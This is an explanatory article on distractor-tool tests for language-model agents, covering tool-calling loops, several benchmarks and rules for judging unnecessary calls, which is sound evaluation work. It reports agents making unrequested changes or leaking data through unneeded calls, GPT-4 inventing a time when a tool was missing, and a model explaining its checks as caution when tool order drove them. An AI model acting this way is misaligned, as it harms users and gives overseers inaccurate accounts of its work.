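# Distractor tools: testing whether language-model agents call only the tools a task needs

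## How agents call tools, and what a final score leaves out

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up an order or send an email, it needs tools, which are pieces of software that a developer describes to the model and runs on its behalf. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. An agent often has far more tools than a task requires, so part of its job is to call only the ones it needs. A distractor-tool test measures how well it does this. The tester gives the agent the tools a task requires, adds working tools that it doesn't, and records whether the agent completed the task and which unneeded tools it called.

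### The tool-calling loop

The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop to ReAct, an early prompting method in which a model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action and observes the result. Commercial interfaces now build much the same cycle into their request format.

The developer first writes a definition for each tool. In OpenAI's interface, as the company's guide OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out, a definition holds a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool takes. The model never sees the code behind the tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* calls the arrangement a contract: the model only emits a structured request, and the developer's application (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's own servers) does the actual work. For tools that run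 in the application, the cycle goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's message together with the definitions of all the tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, each giving a tool's name and a set of arguments.
3. The application runs those calls.
4. The application sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the results.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool, or until something else ends it, such as a length limit or a refusal.

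The *harness* is the software that handles the application's part of this loop. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer instead of another call. The basic loop doesn't check whether a call is worth making, either before or after it runs.

### A refund and a receipt

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks an agent to refund an order and send a receipt. The agent has seven working tools.

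| Tool | What it does | Role in this task |
|---|---|---|
| get_order | Returns the amount paid, the payment number and the customer's email address | Essential |
| issue_refund | Returns a given amount to a given payment number | Essential |
| send_receipt | Emails a receipt for a given refund | Essential |
| list_products | Returns the shop's catalogue | Distractor |
| get_shipping_rate | Asks a carrier for the price of sending a parcel to an address | Distractor |
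| cancel_order | Stops an order from going out | Distractor |
| update_address | Changes the customer's saved address | Distractor |

The agent needs three calls. It calls get_order with the order number and reads the amount, the payment number and the email address from the result. It passes the amount and payment number to issue_refund, which returns a refund number, and then passes the refund number and email address to send_receipt. Then it tells the customer that the money is on its way and stops.

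Calling get_order is essential here only because the agent has no other way to learn the payment number. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. A shop that followed this advice might build an issue_refund that takes no arguments, and get_order could then be unnecessary for the same customer request. So a tester has to decide which tools are essential for each combination of task and toolset.

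Published tests use the same kind of mixture, usually with more tools. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has a language model write distractors that belong to the same scenario as the user's request but cannot achieve its goal. For someone booking a flight, these might show a seat map or download the airline's logo. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses a registry of 100 synthetic tools, including some risky distractors that send emails or delete files.

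While the agent works, the harness records every call with its arguments and result. This record, together with the final answer, is the *trajectory*. The tester uses it to check whether the agent made all the required calls and whether it made any others. An agent can do well on one check and badly on the other. For example, it might refund the money and forget the receipt but touch nothing else, or it might complete all three steps and also change the customer's address. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) sorts simpler decisions in a similar way, by whether a tool was necessary and whether the model called it. It counts a mismatch when the model doesn't call a necessary tool or calls an unnecessary one.

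A single score for the final result leaves out much of this. Hu and colleagues describe how benchmarks moved from checking whether a call had valid syntax and arguments towards checking whether the agent finished the task. That was progress, since an agent can make a valid call and still fail to get the customer a refund. But if the check for the refund task is that the money went back and the receipt went out, an agent that browsed the catalogue, priced a parcel and read the order four times gets the same mark as an agent that made three calls. A stricter tester could compare the shop's database before and after the task and would notice a cancelled order, but would still miss the visit to the catalogue, because reading doesn't change the database. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) cites recent work arguing more generally that the accuracy of the final answer is not enough to diagnose what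 went wrong along the way.

The gap matters more when developers train on the final score. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found that when reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer, the number of turns with tool calls rose by 65% over the course of training. When they changed the reward to include efficiency as well, tool-call turns on mathematics benchmarks fell by 66.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, with no loss of accuracy. So, at least in mathematics, many of those calls had contributed nothing to the answers.

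### What an unneeded call can cost

The most obvious problems with an unnecessary tool call are the added fees and delay, both noted in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's documentation, each call adds at least one round trip between the model and the application, which can take longer than the rest of a trivial task.

Unneeded calls also take up space in the *context*, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Because the application sends back the earlier conversation at each step, the result of an unneeded call stays in the context. If the refund agent calls list_products first and gets five hundred items back, the model receives those items again when it fills in the refund amount and when it addresses the receipt. Even a tool that the agent never calls takes up some space. OpenAI counts tool definitions against the context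 limit and bills for them as input, and it suggests, as a soft guideline, offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

Extra context may also make the answers worse. When Zeng and colleagues gave six frontier models tools for school-level arithmetic problems that the models could mostly solve unaided, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4%. They attribute the drop to the clutter that the calls added, which is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. They also picked the easy problems by how well each model had done without tools, which tends to inflate the no-tool score.

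For many businesses, the other two consequences of an unnecessary call will matter more. A call can expose data. For example, get_shipping_rate sends the customer's address to an outside carrier even when the task involves no shipping. A call can also make a change that nobody asked for, as cancel_order and update_address do. IBM's *Function calling hallucination*, an entry in the company's atlas of AI risks, lists unnecessary actions alongside incorrect and harmful ones, and notes that the harm depends on the action taken. An unnecessary catalogue lookup costs a fraction of a cent, while a wrong address can send the customer's next parcel to a stranger.

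Developers can mark the more dangerous tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting tools to models, has labels for whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it interacts with outside systems. A tool with no labels counts as able to do damage. But every label is only a hint, so a harness that uses labels to decide when to ask for confirmation can miss a destructive call if the tool is mislabeled.

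### Nineteen calls against eleven

The software company Funnel saw some of these problems with Reef, its internal data agent, which searches company metrics and customer conversations. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to one of two models, the open-weight GLM-5.2 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The blog post *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) reports that GLM took 14% longer than Opus to finish a task, even though its model calls were faster, averaging 7.8 seconds against 18.1. GLM made more tool calls, averaging 19 per task against 11 for Opus.

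The extra calls do not obviously explain the whole delay. If each model call produced one tool call, GLM would have spent about 148 seconds per task generating text and Opus about 199, so GLM would still have been faster. The lost time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps into running the queries or into model calls that the tool count does not capture, but the blog gives no breakdown.

GLM executed the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, the agent kept repeating the query to get more data from a tool that only ever showed a preview of 20 rows. Every call succeeded, so an error log would not have shown the problem. The agent needed the query tool for the task but kept calling it long after it had stopped being useful. This is why the second question in the test covers needless repeats of an essential tool as well as calls to distractors.

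Funnel doesn't report sorting the calls into necessary and unnecessary, and its blog has no figures comparing the quality of the two models' answers, so the difference between 19 and 11 shouldn't be read as eight unnecessary calls. The blog also leaves out the number of tasks, which could matter a lot. If GLM had handled fifty tasks, the two runaway runs alone would account for nearly all of the gap in the averages, but over five thousand tasks they would have almost no effect.

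Some of the fault lay outside the model. Some of Funnel's saved instructions referred to database tables and fields that did not exist, some tools had ambiguous descriptions, and the harness had no safeguard against repeated calls. Opus got past most of these problems, but GLM did not. armincat concludes that the harness matters as much as the model's intelligence. One comparison can't establish that, but the faults were real, and a test that used the same harness would have counted all of them against the model.

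### Declining when no tool fits

The best-known measure of restraint in tool calling is part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). That measure is older than most distractor-tool tests and requires something simpler of the model. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe the leaderboard as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls.

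A basic BFCL item has a question, one or more function definitions and an expected call. In an example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model is given a function for binomial probabilities and passes if it calls the function with 20 trials, 5 successes and a probability of 0.6. The package page, UC Berkeley's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions of the benchmark. The later ones add functions from real users, then conversations of several turns, and then web search and memory.

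Some BFCL items have no expected call because none of the available functions fits the request. Declining to call anything in these cases is known as *irrelevance detection*. According to *LoopTool* (2025), the score is the share of items in the set for which the model correctly makes no call. EvalScope, a toolkit for running evaluations, lists 240 of these items in one subset of version 4 and 884 in another, out of 5,106 items in the benchmark. Under the grading instructions that *UniACE* (2026) uses for its version of the test, a model passes if it answers directly, politely refuses, or explains what the tools cannot do, and fails if it calls an irrelevant tool.

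This is not trivial for models. Zeng and colleagues reported an average of 80.2% for the leading models they tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and 62.5% for open-source ones. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

The score has two known weaknesses. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that the functions in these items often have little to do with the question, which makes the mismatch easy to spot. They also note that the test only checks whether the model made a call, and ignores what it did instead. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second weakness can hide many wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was given 500 questions that it could answer from memory, and it got 99.4% right without a tool. With a related but useless tool available, it got only 23.4% right, yet it called the tool in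 just 7.8% of trials, so a score that only checked for calls would have passed it in more than 90% of them. In one case, the model correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

Even a perfect irrelevance test would not measure how well an agent chooses from a mixed toolset. If the refund agent has only list_products and get_shipping_rate, it should make no calls, so a model that never calls tools would get full marks on every item of that kind. With all seven tools available, the same model would fail because the customer would get no refund. The agent now has to make three particular calls in order and, at each step, avoid four other working tools, some of which look reasonable. cancel_order is an obvious example, since a customer who wants a refund may well want the order stopped too.

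Older results suggest that calling correctly and declining correctly are separate skills. Ross and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B made the right call on 68.3% of BFCL items that needed one, but scored 36.5% on irrelevance items, where the model should call no tool. A much smaller model, xLAM 7B, scored 58.3% and 79.8% on the same two measures. Neither score reflects stray calls in the middle of a longer task that otherwise goes well. The refund task most resembles an irrelevance item after the agent has sent the receipt, when all seven tools are still available and it should call none of them.

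## What makes a tool a distractor

A distractor is a valid tool that the task doesn't need. If the refund agent calls list_products, the tool works as described and returns the shop's real catalogue. The call is a mistake only because the refund doesn't depend on the catalogue.

Whether a tool is essential depends on the starting situation as well as on the request and the toolset. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant with 34 tools for jobs such as messaging, reminders and phone settings. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent has to call set_cellular_service before send_message will work, although the user doesn't mention settings. If the service were already on, set_cellular_service would be a distractor.

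### Broken, misdescribed and missing tools

Agents also make mistakes because of faults in the toolset. A tester should distinguish these faults from distractors, because the agent should respond differently to each.

If an essential tool is broken, the agent should look for another way to do the same job. *Agent Planning Benchmark* tests this separately, with 300 cases in which a critical tool returns an error and the toolset contains a substitute under a different name. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases. GPT-4o did so in only 42.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again in 24.3%.

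A false description may lead an agent to choose the wrong tool through no fault of its own. If the description of cancel_order said that it refunded the customer, an agent that needed to issue a refund would be sensible to call it. Lu and colleagues tested a milder version of this by removing the one-line summary from the tools' documentation. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0 to 69.3 out of 100, whereas adding every spare tool in the sandbox lowered it by only 2.5 points.

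If a needed tool is missing, the agent should stop and say so. In one ToolSandbox task, the researchers withheld the tool that gives the current time. GPT-4 invented a time and passed it to timestamp_diff, which calculates the gap between two times. The agent would have needed timestamp_diff if the current-time tool had been available, but it should have stopped when it had no way to get the time.

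A model can be good at ignoring distractors but bad at noticing that a tool it needs is missing. On the distractor cases in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro tied for the best score, with 76.4% of answers correct. When the testers removed critical tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the task was impossible in only 16% of cases. GPT-5 scored 67.0% on the distractor cases but recognised 75% of the impossible tasks.

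### Tools as preconditions and effects

*ToolChoiceConfusion* formally describes when an agent needs a tool. It borrows from classical planning, a branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal.

Each tool has a set R of preconditions, which are the items the agent must have before it can call the tool, and a set E of effects, which are the items the call produces. The state s is the set of everything the agent has so far. A call adds the tool's effects to the state, so the new state is s ∪ E. The goal g is also a set, and the task is complete once s contains all of g. The paper then separates three properties:

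- A tool is *relevant* if its name or description relates to the user's request.
- A tool is *executable* if the agent already has all of its preconditions, so that R ⊆ s.
- A tool is *causally sufficient* if it is executable and lies on a path to the goal. A path is a sequence of tools in which the starting state and the earlier calls supply every tool's preconditions, and the final state contains g.

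The last definition is too broad. A call in this scheme only adds to the state, so an agent can put any executable tool at the start of a working path and the path will still work. For example, reading the catalogue and then making the refund counts as a path to the refund. The definition excludes distractors only if the path must be the shortest or use the fewest resources. The paper's filtering method adds this condition, and the experiments use the shortest path.

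### Moving a dentist appointment

The paper's main example is a request to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. At the start, the agent has a date, a description of the event and a new time. The goal is a state that contains event_updated. The table applies the three properties to six calendar tools, assuming that the last four have the usual requirements for tools of their kind.

| Tool | Relevant? | Executable at the start? | On the shortest path? |
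|---|---|---|---|
| search_events | Yes | Yes | Yes, as step 1 |
| update_event | Yes | No, it needs the event's ID | Yes, as step 2 |
| read_event | Yes | No, it needs the event's ID | No |
| delete_event | Yes | No, it needs the event's ID | No |
| create_event | Yes | Yes | No |
| check_availability | Yes | Yes | No |

Choosing tools by relevance would keep all six, while choosing by executability would keep only search_events, create_event and check_availability. Of these, create_event is the most worrying because it can run immediately and looks like progress, but would leave the user with two dentist appointments. The shortest path begins with search_events, which returns the event's ID, and ends with update_event.

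The scheme has no good way to represent damage. Because nothing ever leaves the state, an agent could find the appointment, delete it and then "update" it, and the state would still contain event_updated. To handle this, classical planners usually let an action make facts false as well as true. Here, only an optional risk level marks delete_event as more dangerous than a lookup.

### Five classes of distractor

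*ToolChoiceConfusion* uses five classes of distractor in its test. The right-hand column gives an equivalent for each from the refund task. Two of these tools are invented because the shop has none that fit.

| Class | Example from the paper | Equivalent in the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant but wrong | create_event, when the user wants to change an existing event | cancel_order |
| Premature | update_event, before the agent has the event's ID | issue_refund, before the agent has the payment number |
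| Near-duplicate | search_email_ids alongside search_emails | A find_order tool that also returns the payment number |
| Risky | send_email, delete_file | update_address |
| From another domain | Finance, security or database tools | A staff payroll tool |

These classes are more a checklist for designers than a classification, because they can overlap. For example, cancel_order is both relevant but wrong and risky. A premature tool is a distractor only at the current step, since the agent will need it a step or two later. The paper reports totals for wrong and premature calls but doesn't break the errors down by class, so readers can't tell which kind of distractor causes the most errors.

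### Showing only the next needed tool

The paper's filtering method removes distractors before the model sees them. Starting from the current state, it tries every executable tool, adding that tool's effects to make a new state. It repeats this from each new state until one contains the goal. Because it tries shorter sequences first, the first path it finds is the shortest. It then shows the model only the first tool on that path and searches again after the model's call.

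The researchers tested the method on 102 tasks, split equally among calendars, email and files, using all 100 tools in the registry. They used four models: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro Preview, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model attempted every task under six rules for choosing which tools to show, for a total of 2,448 runs. The tools returned scripted outputs, and each run had a limit of six steps.

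| Tools shown at each step | Average number shown | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Premature actions per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 0.03 | 24,569 |
| Best 5 by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 | 0.03 | 4,407 |
| Best 10 by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 | 0.06 | 5,039 |
| All executable tools | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 | 0.00 | 4,354 |
| All tools on the shortest path | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2,555 |
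| Only the next tool on the path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,405 |

When the model saw only the next needed tool instead of all 100, completion rose from 83% to 99%, wrong calls almost disappeared, and token use fell by about 90%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion rate rose the most, from 48% to 94%. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even when shown all 100 tools, though Nova 2 Lite made 1.10 wrong calls per task.

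The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that sees one tool and is told to pick exactly one can hardly pick the wrong one. The filter determines the choice, and it can do so only because someone has written down the goal and the preconditions and effects of all 100 tools. A shop with that much information about refunds could almost run the three calls in a fixed order and use a model only to fill in the arguments. The result is therefore better evidence of how many errors came from choosing between tools than of how to run an agent when nobody has written down that information.

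More surprisingly, models did worse with about six executable tools than with all 100. The next needed tool is always executable, so it should have been among the six. This may be because showing only executable tools hides update_event until the agent has an ID, so at the first step the model sees create_event but not the tool it should be working towards. The paper doesn't test this explanation. Either way, performance must depend on more than the number of distractors. Models also did badly with the keyword shortlists, but some of those failures probably happened because the shortlist left out a tool the model needed.

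A run counted as a failure if the model called a tool that had no scripted output for that task. A real agent that looked something up unnecessarily would usually get an answer and carry on. The completion figures therefore include a penalty for some unneeded calls, and distractors may appear to reduce completion more here than they would with working tools. Nova 2 Lite finished every task despite its wrong calls, so those calls must have gone to tools that did have scripted outputs.

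### How designers make distractors and check them

The simplest source of distractors is the set of tools that other tasks need. In ToolSandbox, Lu and colleagues gave the agent the necessary tools plus 0, 3, 10 or all of the remaining ones. They added the closest tools first, ranking them by whether they shared a domain with the necessary tools and how similar their text was. Taking distractors from other tasks guarantees that they are valid, because each is a working tool with its own purpose.

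GPT-4o's score fell slightly as the distractors increased, from 75.1 with none to 72.6 with all of them, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell from 67.2 to 58.8. Both models date from 2024 and are long out of date. The scores measure how closely a trajectory matches a set of *milestones*, which are events that must happen, such as a message with the right text reaching the right number. An agent could call distractors along the way without lowering its score, although a separate count of turns could reflect the extra calls. So ToolSandbox shows whether extra tools stopped agents from finishing, but not how often agents used them.

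Reused tools may not be very tempting, since nobody wrote them to resemble the right answer. *Agent Planning Benchmark* instead has a language model write useless tools for each scenario. The prompt requires the same naming style and format as the real tools, and it excludes tools that overlap with the solution or are unrelated to the subject. In one case, the user wants a detailed analysis of a stock, including its key ratios and order book. The distractors include a tool that fetches the company's logo and another that fetches its executives' biographies.

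The benchmark adds 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of these tools to each of 300 base cases, which gives 1,500 cases. Half the base cases ask for a complete plan and half ask for the next step or steps of a task already under way. The models don't run any tools. With complete plans, GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 77.3% to 55.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 79.3% to 67.0%. When models only had to choose the next steps, GPT-5's score fell by 6.7 points and every other model's changed by less than four points. The researchers suggest that a complete plan offers more chances to pick a wrong tool, and that one bad choice can spoil the steps after it.

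Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because the judge counts any use of an added tool as an error. That is fair only if the added tools are useless for the task. The prompt requires this, but a model can fail to follow a prompt, and the human review that the paper describes covers the base tasks before the distractors were added. The logo tool is a safe distractor, but the biographies tool is more debatable, because the user asked for a "comprehensive multi-dimensional analysis" and a company's management can matter to an investor.

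In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) test whether models can pick the correct robot tool from a set that also contains three distractors. To find distractors, the researchers turn every tool's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the tools whose numbers are closest to those of the correct one. They then discard any candidate that could run in the current situation and achieve the task. At least two of the three distractors must come from the same category as the correct tool. Guessing would score 25%. The best models, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.6, chose correctly 74% of the time, and the weakest, Qwen3.5-35B, did so 45% of the time.

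The check removes duplicates, but the written rule also keeps only tools that *cannot* run in the current situation. This would exclude ordinary distractors, which can run but don't help. The paper's own example doesn't seem to follow the rule. For a robot that has to detect an object on a table, the distractors include a depth estimator, which the researchers consider unsuitable for the task because it can't classify objects, though it could presumably still run. Another distractor, a grasp planner, does fit the rule because it first needs to know where the object is. An agent could reject the grasp planner just by noticing the missing input, whereas rejecting the depth estimator takes some understanding of the task.

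An audit can also move tools in the other direction, from distractor to essential. *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows models a picture of a workshop, kitchen or similar place and asks which physical tools a job needs, and in what order. The average picture contains 8.6 tools, of which the job needs 3.1. A language model proposes the distractors, then Gemini 3.1 Pro goes through a shuffled list of all the tools and judges whether each is essential. The researchers can then move a tool between the two groups if a distractor could replace a needed one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the models tested, and it came first, with 21.0% of its answers exactly right against 10.7% for second-placed GPT-5.2. Some of its lead could come from having helped to write the answer key.

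Other designers make the type of distractor adjustable, as with ToolMATH's similarity levels and FuncBenchGen's two kinds of irrelevant function. Testers add canary tools only to see whether an agent will call them.

### Two tools for the same job

Suppose the shop adds find_order, which returns exactly the same information as get_order. The agent can now do without either tool as long as it has the other, so a literal reading of the definition makes both distractors. The sensible fix is to say that the task requires one tool from the pair, which makes using either one correct and using both wasteful.

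Designers mostly avoid the problem by excluding duplicates. The planning benchmark's prompt forbids overlap with the solution, and Lu and colleagues gave each domain a single point of entry for searches. *ToolChoiceConfusion* deliberately includes near-duplicates but accepts only one intended sequence of calls per task, which it acknowledges can penalise a valid alternative. For example, an agent that calls search_email_ids makes no error if that tool returns the ID the next tool needs.

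Distractors are harder to identify when one tool can do the work of several. *Agent Planning Benchmark* tests this case separately and gives every tool a price. For a task about a film sequence, one tool identifies the phases of a ritual for 3 units, another analyses the characters' emotions for 2, and a combined tool does both for 4. The agent could finish the task either way, so the tester can't judge the tools by need alone and has to compare the cost of each route. The benchmark reasonably instructs the judge to accept a cheaper route even if it differs from the reference answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest average cost, at 12.54 units, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest, at 15.40.

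### A tool that is useful only later

At the start of the refund task, the agent can't use issue_refund properly because it doesn't have the payment number yet. If it calls the tool anyway, it must leave the number out or make one up. That is an error, but issue_refund is still an essential tool, and labeling it a distractor would confuse bad timing with a bad choice of tool. It is better to label tools for the whole task and judge the timing of each call separately.

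The filtering experiment supports this. When models saw every tool on the shortest path, including those for later steps, they completed as many tasks as when they saw only the tool for the next step. They made 0.03 wrong calls per task, compared with 1.25 when they saw the full registry. Seeing a needed tool early did almost no harm, at least in tasks this short, so nearly all the benefit of filtering came from removing tools that the task never needed.

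### A lookup that a careful person might make

*ToolChoiceConfusion* lists check_availability as a distractor in the dentist example, though a good human assistant might well check that the user is free at 4 PM before moving the appointment. The tool counts as a distractor only because the goal doesn't require a free slot. If it did, check_availability would be on the shortest path and an agent that skipped it would fail. The paper also treats reading inconsistently. Its sample sequence for drafting an email reply includes read_email, but read_event is a distractor when the agent moves an appointment, even though reading the event would be a quick way to make sure it was the right one.

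People also include tools they don't need. Ma and colleagues had one member of their team answer 100 of the questions about physical tools. The annotator named all the needed tools in a workable order 49% of the time, but did so without extras only 38% of the time. On jobs the annotator knew very well, both figures were 75%. One person's answers can't establish much, but they fit the idea that people add tools as a precaution when they are unsure of a job.

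An unneeded check can be a reasonable response to uncertainty, and a tester who counts every such check as an error will reward agents for skipping them. If a check matters, the tester should make it part of the goal. If it is sensible but not essential, the fairest choice is to leave the checking tool out of the toolset or let the agent use it once without penalty.

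## When a tool call is unnecessary

A tester who has sorted tools into essential ones and distractors still needs a rule for judging individual calls. An agent can call an essential tool far too often, as Funnel's agent did when it ran one query 254 times, and it can have a sensible reason to call a distractor. Researchers mostly use one of four rules, under which a call is unnecessary if it isn't on a reference list, if the agent would have reached the same end state without it, if it adds no evidence, or if it doesn't improve the expected result. The same call is often unnecessary under one rule and necessary under another.

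### Calls that are not on a reference list

The simplest method is to write down the calls that solve the task and count any other call as unnecessary. For the refund task, the list would be get_order, issue_refund and send_receipt, each with the right arguments. An agent that also calls list_products has made one unnecessary call. Once the list exists, a few lines of code can score the agent, and two testers will always get the same count. BFCL scores calls this way, as Kovalenko and Redchych note in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026).

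The method fails when a task has more than one good solution, such as when the shop has both get_order and its duplicate, find_order. If the list of required calls contains only get_order, an agent that uses find_order instead loses marks twice, once for making an unlisted call and once for omitting a required one.

Longer tasks can be completed in many more ways. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an expense audit in which an agent can get the total on a receipt by looking at the photograph, running text recognition or writing a script. On one audit of 32 receipts, four models all succeeded, using 14, 50, 73 and 85 calls. GPT-6.1 Sol needed only 14 because it combined the receipts into four sheets. If the reference solution had read the receipts one at a time, the calls that made those sheets would count as unnecessary, even though they were the reason Sol needed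 so few.

A tester can practically list every acceptable route for seven refund tools, but this is much harder when the agent can write its own scripts.

### The deletion test

A more flexible method is to remove a call from the recorded trajectory and replay the rest. If the remaining calls reach the same end state with no new errors, the removed call counts as unnecessary. Kovalenko and Redchych use this definition to find wasteful calls in EffectWorld, their simulated set of office and shopping tools.

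An agent might handle a refund by calling list_products, get_order, issue_refund and send_receipt. The call to list_products is unnecessary because the customer would still get the refund and the receipt without it, whereas the refund depends on the call to issue_refund. An agent that used find_order instead of get_order would not be penalized, because the test doesn't require a particular sequence of calls.

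If the tester reruns the recorded calls without get_order, the refund will still succeed, because the recorded issue_refund call already contains the payment number. Every lookup would then seem unnecessary. To avoid this, the tester has to record which result each argument came from and treat the argument as missing when that result is gone. Another option is a rule like the one in EffectWorld, which requires the agent to read a record before changing it.

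The tester should compare the replay's final state with the state the task requires, rather than the state the agent reached. If the agent cancels the order without being asked, removing the cancel_order call changes the final database, so a comparison with the agent's own end state would make the cancellation look necessary.

Duplicate tools make it hard to judge calls, just as they make it hard to label tools. If the agent calls both get_order and find_order, testing each call against the full trajectory would mark both as unnecessary, because the other is still there. Keeping the first call deleted while testing the second gives the right number of unnecessary calls, but which of the two is marked unnecessary depends on the order of testing.

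Researchers can also delete something and let the agent continue freely. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a list of search results and keeps everything before that step the same. The agent may then search again and find the missing fact elsewhere. A fixed replay shows whether the recorded trajectory depended on the document, while a fresh continuation shows whether the agent could have managed without it. The fresh continuation is more informative but takes more computation. If the model's choices vary at random, the tester needs several continuations to separate the effect of the deletion from chance.

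### A check that only confirms what the agent believed

The deletion test is most likely to label checks as unnecessary. If a check confirms what the agent already believed, deleting it never changes what the agent does next.

Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, built a task in which checking could never help. A model had to open a door in a simulator, using a register that showed which key worked. Yin told the model in the prompt that nothing would change, that inspecting a key would only repeat what the register showed, and that it could open the door directly. Yin ran 48 versions of the task with different layouts. The model inspected a key first in 14 of the 48 sessions that began with the task, and in none of those that began with two lines of small talk about penguins.

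In all 48 pairs, the model opened the door with the same key whether or not the small talk came first. The matched sessions therefore work as a live deletion test, and they show that the 14 inspections did not change which key the model used. In three of those 14 sessions, the model had named the right key before inspecting it.

The verdict is fair in this case because the prompt had ruled out any benefit from checking, but most real checks could be useful. Suppose the refund agent reads an order, talks to the customer for ten minutes, and reads the order again before sending $200, in case a colleague has already refunded it. If that happens 2% of the time and a lookup costs one cent, the second read prevents an average loss of $4. A reliable check is worth making when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent's belief is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong belief, and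 *c* is the cost of the check.

The deletion test marks the second read as unnecessary in the 98 out of 100 such runs where the order hasn't changed, and as necessary in the other two. The agent has the same information in all 100 runs and correctly makes the same decision each time.

Yin's experiments give a reason not to assume that an agent that checks is weighing the risks, although they don't measure the value of checks like this one, which can reveal something new. In a follow-up with two working keys, the model checked first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, but in only 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. Yin then asked the model twice to explain what it did in each of four selected sessions. When it had checked, it cited caution, and none of the eight replies mentioned the order of the tools. A tester shouldn't excuse a check just because the agent describes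 it as a precaution.

In another follow-up, the model requested inspections of two keys at once in 12 of 48 sessions. The harness allowed only one call at a time, so it rejected both requests and ended the session, and the agent failed the task. A replay of the executed calls would miss the cause because the inspections never ran, so testers should record the calls an agent requests as well as the ones that run.

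### Calls that add no evidence

Many tasks end with an answer instead of a change to a database, and an agent can gather the facts for that answer in many ways. For these tasks, a tester can judge each call by whether it produced new information that the task needed, as Liu and colleagues do in TAE-Bench, a benchmark from November 2026.

TAE-Bench has 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In 148 routine tasks, the agent follows stated rules, such as a company's reimbursement policy. In the other 43, called strategic tasks, it has to work something out for itself, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. All the models use the same harness and catalogue of 27 tools.

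Each task has an *evidence graph*, a map of the facts, intermediate results and end states that could support a correct solution. To build the graphs, three human experts independently solved each task, producing 573 solutions in total. The team then pooled the findings, traced each to its source, merged equivalent ones and worked backwards from the required answer to fill gaps. The finished graphs contain 11,846 claims, about 62 per task, and 25,738 links showing which claims support which.

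For example, one claim in a receipt audit is that a certain expense counts as alcohol. Two other claims support it, one about what the receipt shows and one about the policy on alcohol. Every claim has an automatic check. The check for the receipt accepts either its text or a view of the original photograph, so the agent can use either tool. An agent doesn't have to establish every claim, because different solutions use different parts of the graph.

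A program then labels every call except the final submission:

1. A call that fails is an *Error*.
2. A call with the same tool and arguments as an earlier successful call is a *Repeat*.
3. A call that establishes at least one new claim in the graph is *Effective*.
4. A call that prepared the way for an Effective call is also Effective. If the agent writes a script, runs it and gets new evidence from the output, writing the script earns credit too.
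5. Any other call is *Redundant*.

The table applies these labels to an imaginary refund run. It assumes a graph with three claims: the agent has the order details, the refund has gone through, and the receipt is on its way.

| Call | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| list_products | Returns the catalogue, which supports none of the claims | Redundant |
| get_order | Returns the order details | Effective |
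| get_order again | Returns the same details | Repeat |
| issue_refund with a mistyped payment number | Fails | Error |
| issue_refund with the right number | Makes the refund | Effective |
| send_receipt | Sends the receipt | Effective |

The *effective interaction rate* (EIR) is the share of calls that are Effective, which here is 3/6, or 50%. A model's EIR is the average over the tasks it solved, with each task counting equally.

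### Results for 27 models

Liu and colleagues ran 27 models on all 191 tasks. In their clearest example, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved the same task, but Sol made three calls and DeepSeek made 15. Two of each model's calls returned new evidence, so the EIR was 67% for Sol and 13% for DeepSeek.

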